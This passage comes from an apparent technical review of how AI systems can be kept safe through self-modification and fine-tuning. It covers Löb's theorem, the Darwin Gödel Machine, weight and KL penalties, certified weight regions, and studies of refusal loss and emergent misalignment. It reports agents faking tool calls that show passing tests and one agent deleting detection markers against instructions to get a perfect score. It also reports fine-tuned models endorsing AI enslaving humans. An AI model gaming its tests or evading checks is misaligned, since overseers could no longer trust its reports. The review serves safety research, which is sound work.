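Löb's theorem seems strange, because mathematicians trust such systems all the time. The explanation uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any statement S, even a false one such as "deleting every file is safe", let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S". If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results, T can derive S. This argument can itself be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".

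Now suppose T also contains the principle that if T proves S, then S is true. Then T can prove "if T proves L, then S". That sentence is L, so T has proved L, and S follows. If T contained this principle for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

A can get around the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than B, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation reasons in a weaker system than the one before, until there is no strength left to give up. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline, but they have drawbacks, and in one of them agents conclude that standard set theory contradicts itself.

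The obstacle arises only when an agent must approve its successor by the successor's own standard of proof. People who keep a fixed proof checker outside the agent avoid it, because they can trust the checker without proving its soundness in the same system. The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Armstrong pointed out in 2013 and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes. That paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. The conditions are for idealised agents, and nobody has shown that a language model meets them.

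### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

The first well-known system to put the idea into practice did not require the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, giving a coding agent another tool might help or confuse it, depending on the model and the task. The system therefore makes the change and tests the result.

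It starts with one coding agent: a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
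4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

Only the software around the model changes, so this is what the report earlier called learning in the scaffold and tools. After 80 cycles, the best agents had gained better editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages.

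| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after replacing the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last three rows suggest that the agents did more than adapt to one model or one set of tasks, although the final gain is small. Self-modification also mattered, since gains soon tapered off when the first agent made all the changes and never improved at making them.

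The best SWE-bench agent also descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine would have had to prove in advance that such changes were worth making. The archive let Zhang and colleagues keep a poor version and see later whether its descendants improved. That suits a research sandbox better than a product, where customers would be using the poor version in the meantime.

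Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But they caught an agent gaming a test. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call, with results showing that all tests had passed. They ran the system for 150 cycles to see whether it could fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a call it had never made.

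One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found no invented tool calls even though the model could still make them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented calls from the output. A procedure that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. Because each modification was a readable edit to a program, Zhang and colleagues could identify the lines responsible.

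The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, which cheated more often when the functions were visible. Hiding them was not enough, because the scoring depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. A test of a self-modifying system is more secure if everything it uses for measurement is outside the code that the system can edit.

A high score may also be a poor guide to what an agent will produce next. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents which are better at coding are better at improving themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding performance and the ability to self-improve. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task,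 leaving less opportunity to test each version before use.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If that procedure includes the safety checks, one bad change could weaken the checks on every later change.

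## Limiting how far the weights may move

A developer can limit where the weights move without changing the learning rule. The loosest methods penalize moving away from the tested version, so the weights move only as far as improvement on the new task justifies. Stricter methods hold some weights fixed. The strictest let the weights move only inside a region where every setting provably meets a specification, a precise, testable statement of what the system must or must not do.

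### A price on changing important weights

Some weights matter a great deal to an ability and others hardly at all. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) built on this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose a model has learned task A and now has to learn task B. EWC trains it on this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

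L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*_i is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the importance of weight i to task A. To estimate it, the developer runs the old model on examples from task A, measures how sharply the log-probability of the answer changes as the weight changes, squares the result and averages:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

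This takes little data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples gave a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by one unit adds 5 to the penalty, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 equally far adds 0.05. Training on task B will therefore mostly change the second weight.

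However, EWC's penalty sets no fixed limit on how far a weight can move. If the loss on task B falls by 2 for each unit that the important weight moves, the weight settles 0.2 from its old value, but if the loss falls by 20 per unit, it settles 2 away. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) objects that a strong enough reward overrides the penalty, and that safety can then degrade without limit. In its experiments on small grid worlds, agents trained with EWC forgot safety rules from an earlier task.

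EWC also estimates the importance of each weight separately, at its old value. If a model multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, but EWC penalizes both changes. It can also penalize two changes too little when each is harmless alone but the combination is harmful.

### A price on changing outputs

A developer can instead penalise changes in what the model does. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. For an old model π₀ and a new model π, it is:

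KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over all outputs y. If the old model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and the new one refuses it half the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping the models changes the result to 0.51. The version above, which averages over the old model's outputs, is called forward KL, and the swapped version is called reverse KL.

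Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a reverse KL penalty from the reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why this can help, using a simple mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. Training only on examples of the new behaviour drives the share of the old one to zero, whereas a reverse KL objective whose target includes the old behaviour preserves it. However, this protection can fail if the old behaviour becomes rare, because the batches of its own outputs that the model learns from may then contain no instance of it. Mixing in some old examples remedies this.

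KL divergence is also an average over prompts. Suppose an update cuts the refusal rate from 99% to 1% on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The divergence on that prompt is 4.5, which is very large, but the average is 0.00045, so a penalty on the average would barely increase.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained one group of models by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating answers from elsewhere, and another by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their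 older abilities almost intact, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal of theirs.

To find out why, they built a toy version that they could run many times. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. A curve based on forward KL, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

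Distances between weights were much worse predictors of forgetting in the toy task. The sum of all weight changes had an R² of 0.34. A distance that weights each change by its Fisher importance, essentially the quantity that EWC penalises, reached 0.58. Some models forgot after their weights had changed very little, and others did not forget even though their weights had changed a lot.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would solve the toy task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning preserves abilities only because it tends to find a solution close to the starting point. It does so by raising the probability of successful outputs that the model already produces.

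Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found the same ranking in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where supervised fine-tuning produced both the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept its earlier skills better than a supervised one despite diverging more. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found two models with nearly the same score, though one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

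Poorly chosen settings may also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated some of the earlier experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning on tool use scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. When the new task was legal reasoning, it still did worse than a method that trains on the model's own outputs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) likewise found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than whether the model trained on its own outputs.

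Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require testing old abilities. They tracked three standard measures of how far the weights had moved, and none differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. A cap on any of those distances would therefore have been a poor safeguard. Testing worked better, and three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine.

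KL divergence is a reasonable warning sign for developers to monitor during fine-tuning, and a much better one than weight distance. But limiting it doesn't guarantee that any particular ability or safeguard survives.

### Freezing layers and training small add-ons

Freezing is a stricter limit, because no reward can move a frozen weight. A developer may freeze every layer except the last, or freeze the whole network and train a small add-on. The best-known add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds to a large grid of weights W the product of two thin grids:

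W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Deleting BA removes the update and restores the tested model exactly.

Freezing some of the weights limits the directions in which a model can change, but not how far it can change. If a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, and the first is frozen, changing the second can still produce any output. Similarly, retraining only the last layer of a classifier can reverse all its decisions.

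Limits of this kind are at least easy to check. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) covers caps on the overall size of the change, its rank (the 8 in the LoRA example), and the number of weights changed. Shang and colleagues designed cryptographic proofs that a company could use to show a regulator that its fine-tuned model stayed within such a cap, without revealing the weights. They tried the proofs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A low-rank update can still remove a model's refusals, and Shang and colleagues state explicitly that a valid proof does not show whether the model behaves well.

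### Starting from the behaviour instead of the distance

All the limits so far require the developer to choose a number, such as λ, β or a rank, without knowing how it will affect the model's behaviour. With a certified region, the developer instead starts by stating which behaviour must be preserved, then computes how far each weight can move without losing it.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give the fullest account of this approach. Let M be any procedure that takes the current weights θ and some new data D' and proposes a change. Let φ be a score for failure on one case, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The procedure is δ-safe if:

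for every D': E[φ(θ + M(θ, D'), x, y)] ≤ δ

E stands for the average over the cases that the original task produces, each an input x with its right answer y. With δ = 0.1, the updated model may get at most 10% of these cases wrong, whatever data it learned from. "Every D'" includes data that an attacker has chosen. The definition doesn't require the model to do well on the new task, so a procedure that never changes the weights is δ-safe as long as the starting model's error on the original task is already within the limit.

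A certified region, which researchers call a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weight settings that contains the current one and in which every setting has an average failure of at most δ. Once a developer has such a region, they can make any learning rule δ-safe by adding one step. After each update, if the weights have left the region, a program moves them to a nearby point inside it. This works whether the update came from supervised training, reinforcement learning or a corrupted dataset.

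### A region for two weights

The true set of acceptable weights can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, the model with two weights in a row outputs w₂ × w₁ × input. The tested version has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so it outputs 6 when the input is 1. The specification requires this output to stay between 5 and 7.

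One box has w₁ between 1.83 and 2.16, and w₂ between 2.74 and 3.24. All the numbers are positive, so the smallest possible answer is 1.83 × 2.74 = 5.01 and the largest is 2.16 × 3.24 = 7.00. Every setting in the box meets the specification, and no other box around the tested version has much more area.

To project an update back into the box, the program treats each weight separately. It lowers any value above the upper limit to that limit, raises any value below the lower limit to that limit, and leaves the rest unchanged.

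| Proposed weights | Answer before projection | Weights after projection | Answer after projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.10 and 2.90 | 6.09 | 2.10 and 2.90 | 6.09 |
| 2.50 and 3.60 | 9.00 | 2.16 and 3.24 | 7.00 |
| 2.40 and 2.60 | 6.24 | 2.16 and 2.74 | 5.92 |

In the last row, the proposed weights already met the specification, but the program moved them anyway because they were outside the box. The box leaves out many acceptable settings in which one weight compensates for the other. This gives the model somewhat less freedom to learn but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

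### Bounding a whole network

A real network has too many weights to check the corners of the box one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all in a single pass. It starts with an input and the limits on the first layer's weights, and computes the lowest and highest possible value for each number the layer produces. It then passes those ranges through the next layer, and so on to the output. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

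For a classifier, the method then compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the right class still scores highest, every setting of the weights in the box classifies that case correctly. On that sample, every model in the box is at least as accurate as the share of cases that pass this test.

These bounds are sound but pessimistic. Suppose a number h lies between 1 and 2, and the network later subtracts h from itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of h as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. The count of failures is pessimistic as well. One test case may fail only if a weight rises, and another only if the same weight falls. No single model would fail both, but the method counts both as failures.

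### Searching for a useful region

A box that contains only the tested model is a valid region, but it allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for a large one by gradient steps on the limits themselves, using this objective:

size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case failure in the box)

The search widens the box, while a multiplier λ pushes it to shrink whenever the worst-case failure exceeds δ. Accuracy jumps as answers flip, so the search instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the right class, which changes smoothly. The final certificate uses real accuracy.

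The largest box was not the most useful. As the search continued, the box grew by widening the limits on weights with little influence, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore saved boxes during the search and later chose either the one nearest to the proposed weights or the one that gave the lowest loss on the new data.

Knowing something about the next task helped much more. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using a small sample of that task to decide which weights to give more room to move raised average accuracy to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Without such a sample, the best result from fixing important weights was 39%. Developers can't always supply this information, because in continual learning the next task is often unknown.

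When the model learns a series of tasks, the program computes a region for each task and keeps the weights where all the regions overlap. The overlap can only shrink, so the model gradually loses room to learn. If the developer has kept some old examples, the program can compute a new region around the current weights.

### How many test cases a certificate needs

The definition of δ-safety concerns the average over everything the original task might produce, but a developer can test only a sample, which may be unusually easy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray by chance. To certify a failure rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β from N cases, the developer needs:

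measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 cases and 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and ln(1/β) is 4.605. The correction is √(4.605 / 20,000) = 0.015, so certifying at most 10% error requires a measured error of about 8.5% or less. With 1,000 cases, the measured error must be 5.2% or less. With 230 or fewer, even a measured error of zero isn't enough.

The measured error here is the worst case over the whole box, not the error of the current model, so one correction covers every setting of the weights in the box, including those that training will reach only later. Each test case either passes or fails for the box as a whole, so the inequality applies to the results as it would to a series of coin tosses.

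This reasoning works only if the box was fixed before the developer tested it on the sample. If the search widened the box until it just passed on those same cases, they no longer represent new cases fairly, and the inequality doesn't apply. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for cases held out during training, but the pseudocode in their appendix uses the same dataset for training and the search, and includes no separate set for the certificate. Following the pseudocode literally would prove something about the training examples, but not the 99% claim about new ones. The developer can fix this by holding out 10,000 cases from both training and the search.

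Choosing among several saved boxes also makes the error limit slightly stricter, because all their certificates must hold at once. With the Split-MNIST settings, the search saves a box every 20 steps for 200 steps, so there are ten boxes. Dividing β by ten lowers the permitted error from 8.5% to 8.1%.

### Results on small networks

The closest predecessor is InterContiNet, described in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). It also confines weights to boxes, each inside the one before, but it starts with a large box and shrinks it until enough training examples pass. In one run, a model reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. The developers chose to protect 95% of that accuracy, which guaranteed at least 90.5% on the training data from then on.

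Wołczyk and colleagues tested it on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Their network had two hidden layers of 400 units, with about half a million weights in total. In the easiest version, the model is given the pair each digit belongs to. In the second, it chooses between two answers without that information, and in the hardest, it must choose among all ten digits. The figures are average accuracies over all five tasks at the end of training.

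| Method | Pair known | Two answers, pair unknown | All ten digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet was not much less accurate than EWC despite its guarantee, and it was far more accurate on all ten digits. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in outputs and offers no guarantee, beat InterContiNet in both of the harder versions. Its lead was larger on Split-CIFAR-10, the equivalent test with photographs, where it scored 93.0% against InterContiNet's 72.6% when the model was given the task's identity. When the model had to choose among all ten classes, every method scored far below ordinary training on all the data at once.

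Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST with an even smaller network, which had two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one final layer. Over 100 runs, the method was competitive with the uncertified methods in all three versions, and it retained the first task better when the pair was unknown. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse until the weights could barely move. The new method was also faster than InterContiNet, taking 43 seconds to train on two tasks, including 13 to find the region, compared with 70. EWC took 15 seconds, and plain training took 16.

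For Split-CIFAR-10, the researchers used ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights. After the first task, they froze nearly all of the weights and retrained only the classifier on top. The certified method was consistently more accurate than the uncertified ones at telling animals from vehicles in unfamiliar pairs of classes. Its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved, as expected of a worst-case figure.

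The experiments with language models follow the same pattern. In one, five commercial and open models turned comments into lists of numbers, and a single linear layer used these to classify each comment as hate speech or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, computed a region of weights that protected its accuracy there, and then updated it on five other datasets. In a similar experiment, they started with a classifier that labelled English reviews as positive, neutral or negative and updated it on reviews in other languages. In both experiments, the certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, and performance on the new one was often close to the uncertified baseline and sometimes better.

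Those comparisons are less informative than they look, because the hate-speech baseline used only one of the five language models, M2-BERT, and the sentiment baseline used only Voyage-3. A classifier built on a different model may beat the baseline because that model is better. The language models stayed frozen throughout, so the certificates cover only updates to a small classifier. They don't show whether updates to the language model could be certified.

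### Why depth is a problem

A change in an early layer passes through every later one. If each weight in a chain may vary by 10%, the output after two layers can be between 81% and 121% of its original value. After ten layers the range is 35% to 259%, and after fifty it runs from 0.5% of the original to more than a hundred times it. Interval arithmetic also overestimates how far the output can move, and these overestimates accumulate across layers.

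The search has to give early layers very narrow limits to keep the final range acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network, the early layers become effectively frozen and most of the remaining freedom to change is in the last ones. The method then resembles ordinary layer freezing, with the advantage that the layers still free to change have a certificate. The researchers note that the method can in principle apply to a model of any size, but a valid region around a large language model might be too small for any useful learning.

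Even with better bounds, the guarantee would still depend on the specification. A certificate of at most 10% error allows an update that raises the error from 5% to 10%, and all the new errors could fall on comments in one dialect. The certificate covers only the kind of cases in the sample, so it doesn't protect against a new behaviour that appears on other inputs. It also requires a score that a program can compute for each case, so, like Gordon's method, it can't cover rules about deception.

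The method therefore best suits small components whose performance can be measured, such as a content filter that needs frequent updates while the underlying model stays fixed. An advance guarantee would be valuable for these components and for medical devices, whose regulators already allow some changes that the maker has planned and justified beforehand.

### Attempts in 2026 to go further

SafeAdapt extends certified regions to agents that learn by reinforcement. An engineer supplies a function that marks an action, such as stepping towards a hole in a frozen lake, as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to harm. The program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe and computes a box of weights for which the agent's preferred action is safe in all of them. The agent can then learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program projects its weights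 back into the box after each update.

Because the program checks every dangerous state, the guarantee needs no sampling correction. Anisimov and colleagues report that their agents adapted well to new tasks while remaining provably safe on the old one. But the guarantee holds only if the agent always takes its top-ranked action, whereas language models usually choose among several outputs at random. It also requires a list of dangerous states, which is practical for a small grid but not for all the texts a language model might read. SafeAdapt extends the method to a new kind of learning but does not solve the problem of size.

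Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, accepted a weaker guarantee, which let them work with much larger models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA and tried to bound the probability that each of 64 protected facts would be forgotten during the run. For each fact, they tracked the margin by which the model scored the right answer above the strongest wrong one. Before the run, they made small changes to the weights in a rehearsal and measured how the margin responded.

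These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but they failed to predict forgetting. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any the researchers had used to validate their predictions. A method that is accurate close to the tested weights may be of little use for predicting where a full training run will end.

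Su and Zhang had more success when they also measured how much the responses changed during the rehearsal. They certified a fact only if this change was too small to use up the fact's margin and the resulting bound put the probability of forgetting below 5%. This version held in all 112 combinations of model, data and settings they examined. A simpler version that ignored the change certified more facts but failed in 14 of the combinations.

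The runs were short, mostly 40 steps, and the method worked with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, a more elaborate version that many developers use. The rehearsal used the same training data as the real run, in a different order. The bounds can therefore help a developer who has already chosen the data for an update, but they don't cover data that users or attackers supply later.

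## What tests before an update show about the model after it

Certified regions can guarantee a behaviour in advance, but so far only for small networks and components. Developers of large models have to rely on tests, and a test result applies only to the version tested. How well it predicts the next version's behaviour depends on what an ordinary update changes. Most of the evidence on this comes from fine-tuning.

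### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. One pass through one of the collections, Alpaca, raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Some safeguards, such as those against malware and fraud, weakened more than others, so a test of a few topics could have missed much of the damage.

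*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with short LoRA runs of 1,600 examples. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with between 53.5% and 84.4% after fine-tuning that adjusted all its weights.

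The kind of data made a large difference. Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, all 21 trained on Alpaca crossed the 10-point line, as did 18 of 21 trained on a similar collection called Dolly and 15 of 21 trained on coding instructions. Only three of the 42 trained on mathematics problems or medical questions did, all versions of OLMo-2-13B. This could be a reason for developers to prefer narrow tasks, though OLMo was an exception. Compliance also varied by chance, differing by as much as 26 points when Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed.

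The fine-tuned models refused less often, although their internal states still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, at least at the end of the request. This is a narrower failure than catastrophic forgetting and may be easier to repair, though Cao and colleagues did not test a repair.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Weaker refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful, but in 2025 researchers found a side effect that also appears in answers to innocent questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions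 unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or held that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests or models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. The insecure-code models also typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could have passed them.

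Later work found the effect in many other settings. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment has also followed reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the scoring) during a company's real reinforcement learning. The paper also reports it after training with rewards that had no harmful content. The last two cases are more worrying than the insecure code for a system that learns on the job, because nobody has to supply bad examples.

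Some models pick up far more bad behaviour than others from the same training data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, while the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001.

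That is encouraging, but it may not show that newer models are safer to update. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in the newer GPT-4.1 (about 50%) than in GPT-4o. Qwen's unusual architecture may also have protected it, because the LoRA updates changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma's low average includes a score of 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied by chance.

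### When tests after the update miss the change

The usual tests can miss a good deal of harmful behaviour even when they are repeated after each update. Many studies of emergent misalignment rely on eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues averaged results over eight models and found that training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on their own scale. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers also produced a score of zero, while deception rose by 0.31.

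Some misbehaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

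They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code into ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers laid out like code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the problem. A developer who knows what went into the training data can at least write test prompts that resemble it, but this is much harder if the data came from millions of users' sessions.

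### Two models with the same answers

Even a perfect set of questions couldn't fully show how a model will behave after an update if developers asked them only before it. For example, one copy of the earlier model, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn, could have the weights 2 and 3, and another could have 0.2 and 30. Both would multiply every input by 6, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

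Now both copies take one gradient step, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, on an example that pairs the input 1 with the answer 7. The gradient for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, so the copies change by very different amounts:

| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2.06 and 3.04 | 6.26 |
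| Second copy | 0.2 and 30 | 6 | 0.8 and 30.004 | 24.0 |

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general version for neural networks. They start with a list of forbidden answers to particular questions and call a model aligned if it gives none of them. They call it robust to a dataset if it still gives none after one gradient step of any size on that data. They show that, under mild technical conditions, an aligned model need not be robust, whatever the list and the dataset. For a suitable aligned model, there is another that answers every question identically before the step but gives a forbidden answer after it. A test based only on answers before the step therefore cannot certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

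This happens because large networks have far more weights than they need to produce their answers, so many different settings of the weights give the same answers but respond differently to training. Under a second theorem, the number of forbidden answers a model can conceal in this way may grow in proportion to its spare weights, with no upper limit.

To see whether this could happen in real language models, Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They then trained both the fragile and the ordinary versions for one gradient step on harmless data. The figures are percentages of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions.

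| Model | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly | After a step on mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral did better on this test than the ordinary one, so a buyer comparing the two would have chosen the wrong model. In similar experiments, models began to give false answers to trivia questions or to reveal information they had earlier withheld. The effect mostly disappeared when the step used mathematics problems, which were very unlike the data used to make the fragile versions. The researchers could not produce the behaviour with a step size ten times smaller.

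These results prove that such models can exist, but not how common they are, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one. The ordinary models in the table changed little after one step, and the losses that Qi and Cao measured came after many steps. The theorem also covers only tests of a model's answers before the update. Anyone who can see the weights 0.2 and 30, or try the step on a copy of the model, will find the difference immediately.

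### Whether systems drift by themselves

Emergent misalignment begins with particular training data. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a broader possibility, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough changes of any kind if its developers keep using the same unreliable tests, even if they keep selecting for good behaviour.

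The argument uses an analogy from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and the random motion of molecules cools it. Alignment may also be unusual among a system's possible states, so random changes would tend to lead away from it. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but they keep the systems whose misalignment they miss, and these become more common over time.

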